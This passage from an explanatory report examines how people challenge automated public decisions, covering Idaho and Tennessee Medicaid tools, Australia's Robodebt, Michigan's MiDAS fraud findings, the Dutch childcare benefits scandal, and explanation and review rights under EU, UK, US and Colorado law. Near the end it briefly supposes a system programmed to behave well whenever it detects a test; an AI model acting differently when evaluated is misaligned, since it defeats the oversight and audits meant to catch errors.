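An 84 percent success rate without a hearing is good news for people who appealed, but it is weaker evidence about the software than it seems, since some of them may have won by sending in missing paperwork. Much also depended on appealing, because the state corrected one file at a time, while the fault that had affected Hill's category stayed in the software until April 2023. Nearly half of the appeals that reached a hearing took more than 90 days to get there.

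The state could excuse a late appeal for good cause, but it did not tell people this until it had closed their appeals. Its letters also failed to mention that people had 90 days to send in late documents and get coverage back without a gap. Officials said they feared that people would delay if they knew, but the judge found no persuasive evidence for this.

The state argued that the software was designed to check every category and that bad data or staff mistakes had caused the errors. Staff were partly to blame. One employee found no disability marker in the usual place and overlooked the documents that the man's mother had sent. The judge held the state responsible for all of these errors, whatever their cause. He ruled that the letters, the screening of appeals and the failure to consider disability categories broke the law. But he accepted that the state could refuse a hearing to someone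 whose only objection was to the law itself.

The August 2024 ruling decided only whether the state was liable. The Tennessee Justice Center, one of the groups that brought the case, reports in its summary, *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*, that the judge ordered mediation, with a hearing on remedies to follow if mediation failed.

### What the formulas made possible, and at what price

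These cases partly support Kleinberg and colleagues' argument. Once Idaho had to disclose its tool, the plaintiffs could show that it was based on 733 records and that nobody had tested it. It's hard to imagine a lawyer proving anything comparable about 17 years of decisions by Arkansas nurses. The nurses may have made just as many mistakes, but nobody seems to have measured this.

A formula also makes it easier to sue as a group. A class action needs questions common to all its members, and there are such questions when software applies the same rule to thousands of people. The Idaho court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers about $400,000 for the first four years of work, or about $100 for each of the roughly 4,000 people the ACLU counted. The ACLU estimates that the court's early order restoring the old budgets was worth about $30 million a year. It would not have made sense for any one participant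 to pay for the investigation, a problem Citron raised about expert evidence, but the group easily had enough at stake to justify it.

On the other hand, much of what the courts condemned had little to do with formulas. An undefined standard, a hearing officer without power or a letter that hides a deadline would also defeat an appeal against a nurse's decision. Disclosure also came late. Idaho's plaintiffs needed four years to get a ruling on the tool, and Tennessee's needed more than four, with 35 named plaintiffs and a five-day trial. Both groups had experienced lawyers from organizations that could wait years for a result. Fifty people shortchanged by a formula in a small program may never get that kind of help.

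Proving that the tool was faulty did not fix it, either. Winmill found Idaho's tool unreliable in 2016, but the state was still using it nine years later because a replacement needed new data, a willing publisher and federal approval. In the meantime, the court's order restored participants' old budgets, and the settlement later gave them the right to keep those budgets. These protections left the formula unchanged but shifted the cost of the delay from the participants to the state.

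## Automated debts and fraud accusations: did winning appeals stop the errors?

Tennessee's Medicaid agency restored coverage to most people who appealed, but for years it didn't fix the software fault that had affected Michael Hill's category. A similar pattern occurred on a larger scale in Australia and Michigan, where agencies used software to demand money back from people on benefits. Most people who got a ruling won, but the agencies cancelled only the debts in those cases and kept issuing new ones. In the Netherlands, by contrast, for years the highest administrative court upheld decisions that made parents repay a whole benefit over a small mistake.

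### How Robodebt made honest reports look false

Australian law bases many welfare payments on what a person earned each fortnight. Robodebt, the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that began in 2015, compared the earnings recipients had reported with the income figures employers sent to the tax office. Those figures often covered a whole year, and the software spread them evenly across the fortnights.

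In a hypothetical case, Mia Clarke earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her employer gives the tax office only a total for the financial year. The software divides that total by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. If she earned A$1,000 a fortnight, she would be entitled to A$50, so she appears to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights. Although she owes nothing, the department demands A$5,850 and adds a 10 percent "recovery fee", which brings the bill to A$6,435.

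Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same pay every fortnight, but people who move on and off benefits seldom do. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own analysis found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. Government lawyers also warned that year that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and wrongly said that the calculation would not change.

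### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records was only a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply exact pay dates. Under Robodebt, the department told the recipient to explain the mismatch. If she did not, or if staff rejected her explanation, the department raised a debt against her.

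The royal commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains why so many people could not meet that burden. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. The letters went to old addresses, and the designers had deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would respond online. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent did not respond at all.

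People who cooperated could still end up with a debt. Clarke might log on, see the A$26,000, and confirm it because it was right, with no warning that the department would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had averaged debts from the online system, 76 percent of everyone who had been through it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

Terry Carney, a law professor who also sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, saw the shift in the burden of proof as the scheme's central legal flaw. In *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), he notes that only 7 percent of mismatches had previously led to a debt. About 80 percent of the letters the department sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt once it had finished the review. The comparison is a little unfair because the earlier figure may mostly reflect how few cases staff opened. They had looked at only 20,000 files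 a year, about 7 percent of the roughly 289,000 mismatches a year that Robodebt set out to pursue.

### Rulings that the public never saw

A recipient could appeal to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which, unlike Idaho's hearing officer, could set the debt aside. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024) counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of averaging to prove a debt, and about 114 that accepted it. The tribunal therefore questioned averaging in roughly four out of five of these cases.

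Carney made one of those decisions in March 2017. Before the hearing, he had asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to attend. It sent written arguments instead, which did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful.

The department should then have either stopped averaging or appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but it did neither. Its lawyers found no legal error in the rulings and so no ground for an appeal. In May 2018, one recommendation against appealing added that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The tribunal usually published second-tier decisions, whereas first-tier hearings were private and their decisions were not published. So the department did what the tribunal ordered for each person who won and kept using averaging in other cases.

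It justified this partly by pointing out that some tribunal members still accepted averaging. But its duty to litigate fairly required it to tell those members about the rulings against it, and it had not done so. A recipient who appealed in 2018 had to work out an argument that others had already won with many times, and present it to a member who might never have heard it.

Some of the failure was less deliberate. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read Carney's ruling and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Her point about volume is fair, but it hardly explains how a branch of that size could overlook hundreds of rulings on one method.

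Reviews of the whole scheme did not stop the errors either. Newspapers had explained the averaging error by January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry. Officials misled him about the legal advice they had received. In April 2017 he reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available to it, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years. In August 2018 outside lawyers gave the government draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but officials never asked for a final version.

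### What finally stopped it

Two recipients took their debts to the Federal Court in 2019, where any ruling would be public and hard for the department to ignore. Ms. Masterton filed in February. The department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato filed in June. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone and settled Amato's case, agreeing to a court declaration that her averaged debt had no proper basis.

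This was 32 months after Carney's ruling. About 433,000 people had received unlawful debts by the end, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission. The online system had produced fewer than 100,000 averaged debts by January 2017, so stopping when Carney ruled would probably have spared most of those people.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the scheme to save A$4.8 billion, but the royal commission put the savings at A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million.

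Compensation for the harm took longer than the refunds. A first class action led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. Some recipients then appealed because new evidence led them to believe the deal had been unfair, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reported that about 125,000 people had registered. The average payment would therefore be about A$3,800. People who want an individual assessment of their losses will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

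### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud as well as to reclaim money. Its $52 million system, MiDAS, began in October 2013 and looked for conflicts between a claim and other records, such as an employer's account of why a job had ended. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire asking about the conflict and whether she had misled the agency on purpose. If she didn't reply in time, the software could record a finding of fraud without a human checking it.

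As in Australia, the agency treated a missing reply as proof against the claimant. But fraud requires intent, and a missing reply is weak evidence of that. The claimant might have moved, or found a job and stopped checking the agency's messages.

In Michigan, a fraud finding cost much more than an ordinary overpayment because the state added a penalty of four times the disputed benefits. Someone accused of fraudulently collecting $2,000 could owe $10,000, including the original sum. Government Technology reported that the agency collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds.

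People accused of unemployment fraud in Michigan appealed in about 7 percent of cases from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, counted 4,955 cases that ended in an appeal and 62,784 in which the accused person never appealed. Poor notice was one reason. The state auditor found that in 2014 the unemployment agency had not properly notified people it accused, so many missed the deadline, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

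Those who did appeal nearly always won. The auditor found that judges upheld only 8 percent of fraud findings. As with Idaho's reconsidered budgets, that figure alone says little about the people who did not appeal. But Michigan later reviewed their cases too, which makes a comparison possible:

| Fraud findings | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|
| Appealed | 92% |
| Never appealed, software decided alone | 85% |
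| Never appealed, software referred the case to an investigator | About 44% |

The last figure is calculated from the agency's totals and the roughly 44,000 reversals that WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported. People accused by the software alone were almost as likely to have a good case if they did not appeal as if they did, so the low appeal rate was a badly misleading measure of accuracy.

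Findings that investigators worked on failed roughly half as often as those the software closed itself, which is some evidence that human involvement helped. But almost half of the investigators' findings were still reversed, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. A reversal also shows only that the agency could not support the accusation, not that the person was honest. The often-quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier, partial review, which found 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

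Losing nine fraud appeals in ten should have alarmed the agency. These losses may have stood out less than one would expect because judges sided with the agency in only 21 percent of its other cases. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) also describes a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 appeals in April 2015. By then, many of the rulings that could have revealed the problem had been delayed.

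In August 2015, the agency kept MiDAS but stopped letting it decide fraud cases alone, requiring a person to verify each finding. Agency records indicate that officials should have known about the data problem more than a year earlier, according to Government Technology. The agency's review of old cases ended in August 2017 with $20.8 million in refunds.

### Bauserman and the deadline

Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the state for the harm the accusations had done, and spent years arguing over whether they could sue. A 2019 Michigan Supreme Court decision on deadlines for such claims reduced the number of people who could share in any award, as the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) acknowledges. In July 2022 the same court held that claimants could seek money from the state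 for violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024.

More than 3,000 people share that sum, according to Pitt Law's *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, the announcement by the claimants' lawyers. That averages less than $6,700 each before legal fees. The agency had reversed about 44,000 cases, so most of the people it had wrongly accused got no share of the settlement, only a refund of anything they had paid. People who learned of the accusation too late to appeal could also have missed the deadline to sue.

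### The Dutch scandal: a risk model and a harsh rule

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit toward childcare costs and checks later whether they were entitled to it. Between 2004 and 2019 it ordered thousands of parents to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of a tiny error, and labeled many of them fraudsters. Software was only one cause of what people often describe as an algorithmic scandal.

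From 2013 a risk model scored applications, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones. A parliamentary inquiry that reported in 2024 paid particular attention to such discriminatory risk profiles (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024). The model selected people for investigation, as SyRI and Rotterdam's fraud score did, but did not determine what anyone owed.

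Officials also singled out families without using an algorithm. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice*, the report of an earlier inquiry, describes the CAF 11 case, in which officials stopped the benefits of parents who used a childcare agency that a fraud team suspected. Political pressure contributed to this aggressive approach. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes how a fraud by Bulgarian nationals had embarrassed the government, and how the tax authority became more suspicious of benefit claimants who were not Dutch.

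A legal rule that the Dutch call "all or nothing" determined the size of the debts. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 75 percent, or €9,000. When her claim is checked, she can prove payments of only €11,800. A proportionate rule would give her 75 percent of that, or €8,850, and she would repay €150. Under all or nothing, she has not shown that she paid her full share, so she has no right to any benefit and owes €9,000.

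In this example, the model influenced who was harmed and the law determined how severely. If the tax authority had picked her at random, she would still have owed €9,000. If the model had picked her because of her nationality but the law had been proportionate, she would have suffered discrimination and an unpleasant check, but owed only €150.

### Why Dutch appeals failed until 2019

Australians who reached the tribunal could argue that the department had broken the law. In the Netherlands, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, agreed with the tax authority that the law did not allow a smaller repayment. A Dutch parent with her complete file, a lawyer and a prompt hearing could therefore still have lost.

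In October 2019 the court changed its interpretation and allowed proportionate repayment. Parliament had not rewritten the law, which suggests the court could have done this earlier. The 2024 inquiry concluded that the court had approved the all-or-nothing approach for years despite knowing the consequences. It also blamed the government for ignoring warnings about the legislation, and Parliament for passing it, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). The court apologized to parents in 2021, the year the scandal brought down the government.

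No amount of access to the risk model would have won these appeals, which failed for want of a fair standard.

### Three timelines

The next table compares the three systems. The date of a clear warning is a matter of judgment. The table uses Carney's ruling for Australia, the agency's own records for Michigan, and, for the Netherlands, a 2017 report in which the national ombudsman criticized the treatment of parents in CAF 11.

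| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many appealed | About 1 tribunal ruling on averaging for every 800 people with debts | About 7% of fraud cases | No comparable count |
| How appeals ended | About 79% of those rulings went against averaging | Judges upheld 8% of fraud findings | Highest court upheld full repayment until October 2019 |
| From clear warning to end of the practice | 2 years 8 months | More than 1 year | About 2 years |
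| Repayment to people who had not won an appeal | Government announced it in 2020 | Agency finished its review in 2017 | €30,000 each for some 15,000 people by late 2021, while thousands waited |

The Australian appeal figure understates the total number of challenges because it leaves out internal reviews and appeals on other grounds. Hundreds of Australians and thousands of Michiganders won their appeals, but the agencies had no procedure for changing a rule after repeated losses, and no strong reason to want one.

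### Is a uniform error easier to put right?

A supporter of decision tools could reply that when thousands of cases share one error, it is at least easier to find the error and repay people than when each case has a different one.

The Australian department discovered in 2014 that income averaging gave wrong amounts, before it had sent any letters under the scheme. Nobody seems to know how often its staff had made mistakes in the 20,000 manual reviews they did each year before the scheme.

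It also gives some support to the second half. Once the Australian government conceded, it could use its records to find people with averaged debts and refund hundreds of thousands of them, most of whom had never appealed. Michigan reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had contested. Repair has been slower and messier in the Netherlands, where the harm came from many separate choices by officials as well as from a rule. More than 68,000 people there have said they were victims, and NL Times (2026) reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that some 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Paying a fixed sum quickly means some people who were not harmed will receive it, but checking each claim first delays payment to real victims.

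But Australian officials knew what was wrong with averaging for five years before they gave it up. They had a reason to keep it because it was applied uniformly. If a caseworker miscalculates one debt, her agency can admit the mistake and lose only that debt. Admitting that averaging was unlawful meant refunding A$746 million and losing savings that ministers had already counted in the budget. The department instead gave in to each person who appealed, which was far cheaper.

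The same uniformity let the error spread. The first version of Robodebt targeted 866,857 mismatches, which staff would have needed 43 years to review at the old pace of 20,000 a year. Many individual human errors are probably never repaired, but slow human work limits how many people a bad method can affect before someone objects. The same error can also harm people in different ways. A refund is easy to calculate from a database, but the harm from losing a home or falling ill over a false debt is not, so the individual assessments in Australia will take years.

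On balance, the reply is right that an agency can correct a uniform error quickly once it decides to. But it is wrong about the timing, because in all three places agencies made that decision only under pressure from outside the ordinary appeals process.

### A duty to act on repeated losses

Australia has since tried to build the missing procedure. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions, but secrecy about the formula had not been the main trouble, since newspapers were describing it within months. Its recommendations about the tribunal bear more directly on what went wrong. The law that created a replacement, the Administrative Review Tribunal, includes several of them:

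- the tribunal must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law;
- its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in its cases;
- it can compel an agency to attend a hearing;
- a senior panel can decide an important question, and most other members must then take its decision into account in similar cases.

Kyrou, the judge who led the old tribunal when he discussed the bill, thinks these powers would have led it to confront Robodebt by March 2017. He has a stake in the reform, but there is early evidence that the reporting duty works. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2024) asked a newly revived oversight council to investigate a problem with a different method of allocating income to fortnights, and noted that the department had cooperated in identifying it.

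A procedure like this could work even where hardly anyone challenges a debt, because it needs only one appeal that raises the right question. An agency could still try to avoid a ruling by cancelling the debt in any case it expected to lose, as the department did with Masterton. The procedure would not have helped Dutch parents before 2019, because a tribunal can't report an error of law to the government if it believes the agency is applying the law correctly.

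## Do legal rights to explanation and human review help?

Australia's reforms after Robodebt depend on a tribunal noticing that an agency keeps making the same mistake. Most recent European, British and American rules instead give the affected person rights, usually to an explanation, human review or both. Lawmakers have postponed or rewritten several of these rules since 2025, and almost nobody has measured whether people who use these rights get wrong decisions changed.

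The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Who can use it | Covers advisory tools? | What the person can learn | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People facing a significant, solely automated decision | Only if the final decision relies heavily on the output | Meaningful information about the logic | Yes, if the decision rests on a contract or consent |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People facing a significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | Yes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
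| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People facing a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No | Information about the decision | Yes |
| U.S. federal memo M-25-21 | People affected by a federal agency's high-impact AI | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for the decision | No duty to explain individual decisions | Yes, "when appropriate" |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Consumers facing a consequential decision | Yes, if the tool materially influences the decision | Notice, and an explanation of a bad outcome | Yes |

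### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision.

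Public agencies usually rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorizes. In those cases, Article 22 leaves "suitable" safeguards to that law and does not itself guarantee a right to contest the decision. Article 22 therefore gives a benefit claimant a less secure right to challenge an automated decision than it gives a loan applicant.

The word "solely" could also exclude almost any tool if an official makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation,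 because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA claimed it hadn't made the decision.

The court did not say how strong the reliance must be. A claimant has a good argument if officials follow a fraud score in 98 of 100 cases and a weaker one if they follow it in 60, but either way she needs figures that only the agency is likely to have. Cnaf's own advisers were thinking of this problem when they warned that its score might count as an automated decision.

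In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessor had used her data. The assessor might meet this requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, but not by just giving her a complex formula. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

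This puts the customer in a better position than American defendants whom courts have refused access to source code. But the company can still choose which changes to tell the customer about. Stewart notes that *SCHUFA* did not address whether people can test a system for themselves, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did not give them that power either.

The GDPR may change too. In *AI Act*, Kowalski (2026) reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering a draft regulation, published in November 2025, that would amend the GDPR.

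The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations can let software alone make most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The act does not specify what power the human must have.

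These British safeguards apply only when a decision lacks "meaningful human involvement". The Department for Work and Pensions relies on staff to review the claims its tool flags. If that review is meaningful, the claimant has no rights under these provisions. She could argue that the employee merely approved the flag, but she would have to find out what the employee did.

### Has the AI Act's right to an explanation begun?

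The EU's AI Act handles advisory tools better. Its *Article 86*, published by the European Commission, lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision that an organization made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes uses in policing, courts, employment and essential services. According to Kowalski, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, so an agency could not avoid the duty to explain by having an official make the final decision.

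However, Article 86 gives no right to human review or correction. A person who receives a clear explanation still has to find another law under which to challenge the decision.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it is uncertain whether anyone can use it yet. Shortly before that date, the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed the main rules for listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The amendment did not change Article 86's date, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the general start date as unchanged.

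But the provisions that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to anything. A claimant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it. No court appears to have settled the question.

The act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. For systems that public authorities use, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030, so a welfare agency could have until then to bring an unchanged fraud model into compliance.

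The act would probably not cover some of the most harmful software, because it does not treat programs as AI if they only carry out rules that people wrote. Robodebt, for example, simply divided a year's income by 26.

### Federal guidance and Colorado's second attempt

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued M-24-10, a memo on federal agencies' use of AI. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) lists notice, human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions among the memo's requirements. M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, still directs agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, but it drops the general duty to notify people whom a decision harms. People who don't know that AI contributed to a decision have little reason to ask for human review.

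The memo covers advisory tools whose output is a principal basis for a decision, even if a human oversees them. But it binds only federal agencies, and states, counties and local courts ran nearly all the American tools challenged in the cases above. It is also only an instruction to agencies, so an affected person can't sue under it.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI never took effect. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* calls it the first comprehensive state law on the subject. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and the governor signed it on May 14. The old law would have required organizations to take steps to prevent discrimination, while the new one concentrates on notice, records and human review.

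The replacement covers tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives a start date of January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Organizations will have to explain a bad outcome within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026), and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

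The law firm Proskauer notes an exclusion for certain tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The exclusion may be sensible for a program that sorts mail, but a summary that leaves out one medical fact can influence an official as much as a score can.

### Who uses these rights?

There appear to be no public figures on how often people use Article 22 to contest a decision, how often a reviewer then changes it, or whether the organization corrects the record. The same appears true of the new British safeguards and reviews under the federal memo. Article 86 is too recent and too uncertain to have a track record, and Colorado's law has not taken effect.

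Stewart estimates how often people use two related rights, but cites no source for either estimate. Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over information in their credit files, equivalent to about 4 percent of consumers who use credit. In Europe, between 2 and 5 people in every 1,000 ask an organization each year for the data it holds about them. These figures suggest that a right to contest would not overwhelm the organizations that had to honor it, but they don't measure how many people with a good case never use such a right.

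Ordinary appeals provide more informative evidence. Most people who got Idaho's staff to reconsider a care budget, or who appealed to Tennessee's Medicaid agency, won, and they did so without any special right concerning algorithms. In both states, people with specific complaints reached staff who could change the outcome.

Many people never get that far. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed people seeking affordable housing around Boston and land or housing near Chennai, India, as well as officials and the lawyers, case managers and charity workers who helped the applicants. None of the programs used algorithms, so software did not cause the difficulties.

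The researchers found that people needed clear, usable information about a decision but could seldom challenge it without someone's help. They often needed that help throughout the application, not only after a refusal. Near Chennai, applying for housing took years, and applicants first needed a deed to the land. Many were Irula, an Indigenous community with high rates of poverty and landlessness. A right to contest that begins only after a refusal would do little for a family still waiting for a decision.

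Karusala and colleagues also cite research in which vulnerable people subject to AI decisions, including loan decisions, felt indebted and obliged more than they felt wronged. Someone grateful to be considered at all may not ask for a review. Karusala's team wants agencies to do more to prevent wrongful refusals and to help people challenge them. The Idaho judge required something similar when he told the state to find each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut.

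Explanations could even discourage some justified appeals. Abiri draws on research showing that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the authorities explain them in terms they understand. This is a benefit when the decision is right, but if Ana Ruiz got a clear and courteous letter about her 61 points, she might be less inclined to ask what the nurse had ticked.

### What 168 legal cases can show

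Stewart tried to measure whether explanations or evidence matter more, using 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. The disputes cover employment, housing, credit, health care, criminal justice, benefits and online platforms. Among the 120 that had ended, people with access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93 percent), while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. In that one case, California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

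A second comparison separates cases by the quality of the explanation the organization had given:

| Explanation | Succeeded with evidence access | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

People or groups with access to evidence succeeded at almost the same rate whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four that had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. This fits Stewart's view that an explanation alone does not let anyone prove a decision wrong.

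The comparison is weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone with access won, so a good explanation could do little to improve their chances, and the group without access contains only 13 cases. The survey also misses explanations that helped someone recognize or settle a dispute before any formal challenge.

Stewart acknowledges that selection almost certainly explains much of the 93 percent. Suppose 300 people obtain evidence about a tool, and the evidence supports only 50 of their claims. Their lawyers file those 50 cases and win 47. The success rate among filed cases with access to evidence would be 94 percent, even though 250 of the 300 people had learned that they had no case. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases, so access would partly result from having a good claim.

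How Stewart chose and classified cases adds to the problem. Stewart included regulators' consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings, and counted them all as successes. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the tool, and no access if their claim was general. People with specific claims tend to have better cases, so this rule would link access to success even if access made no difference.

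Stewart did all the coding alone. Recoding 50 cases two weeks later gave the same answer on access in 94 percent of them, which shows consistency but not that another reader would agree. Some choices are hard to defend. Stewart coded SyRI's opponents as having full access, although the Dutch state refused to disclose the model and lost partly for that reason. Changing that entry would double the number of successes without access. Stewart also coded Eric Loomis as having no access, although he had his score and the answers used to calculate it.

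The totals don't match either. The main results give 1 success in 11 cases without access, the table on explanations implies 1 in 13, and the case list contains 1 in 14. Stewart's text describes three cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as failing despite access, but the case list marks all three as having no access, which may explain the difference between 11 and 14. The success rate without access is below 10 percent in every version, so the contrast remains, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

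The survey is fairly good evidence that people who go to court without being able to examine a tool usually lose. It does not show how many more people would win if everyone had access, and Stewart does not claim it does. Access also does not help when the law itself is against the person, as the Dutch parents found before 2019.

### Letting people run the tool again

Stewart proposes a right to counterfactual interrogation, which would let a person affected by a decision test the system with changed inputs and see whether the result changes. That person, rather than the organization, would choose which inputs to change.

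In Stewart's invented example, a hiring program rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, with a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She asks for access within 30 days and resubmits her application with the graduation year changed from 1991 to 2011. Her score rises to 0.71. The increase entitles her to an appeal in which the employer must justify the difference, though it does not prove age discrimination. The employer has to run her test on the version of the program that rejected her. If it has not kept that version, the presumption favors her.

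Ruiz could use the same right to rerun her form with the correct box ticked, without a lawsuit or the formula.

The proposal also covers tools that only advise. If changing an input moves the score substantially but the official says the score made no difference, Stewart would ask why the organization uses the tool. That is a fair question for an agency, but it would not necessarily win an appeal like Loomis's, where the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

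Critics could object that people will learn from the tests how to cheat. Stewart would limit each person to 50 tests per decision and estimates that these would cover less than 1 percent of a complex system's possible inputs. Fair housing groups have sent matched applicants to landlords since 1968, and Stewart says the predicted gaming never happened.

That answer works less well for simple tools. The formula that scored Daniel Reyes has a constant and three weights. His lawyer could enter a defendant with no missed dates, no convictions and an age over 25, then change one fact at a time. The four results would be about 11.9, 23.1, 15.4 and 18.2 percent. Converting each probability p back to a score with

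z = ln(p / (1 − p))

gives −2.0, −1.2, −1.7 and −1.5. The differences from the first result are the weights, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. She would have recovered the entire formula in four tests, with 46 left over.

A vendor could therefore lose its secret without disclosing the formula. That loss seems acceptable for bail scores, which defendants can hardly game. For fraud scores, Stewart proposes that licensed representatives run the tests, possibly after a delay. This would protect the agency better, but it would bring back the need for professional help that the proposal was meant to reduce.

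An organization could also cheat by programming its system to behave well whenever it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and mandatory logs that show whether tests and real decisions run the same way. No government appears to have adopted the full proposal, so nobody knows how well these protections would work.

### How institutions respond to a challenge

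A person with good evidence still has to deal with an organization that may not want to change anything. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* examines 43 disputes and identifies six kinds of response:

- **Denying responsibility.** Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued in a discrimination suit that employers made the hiring decisions. The court rejected the argument.
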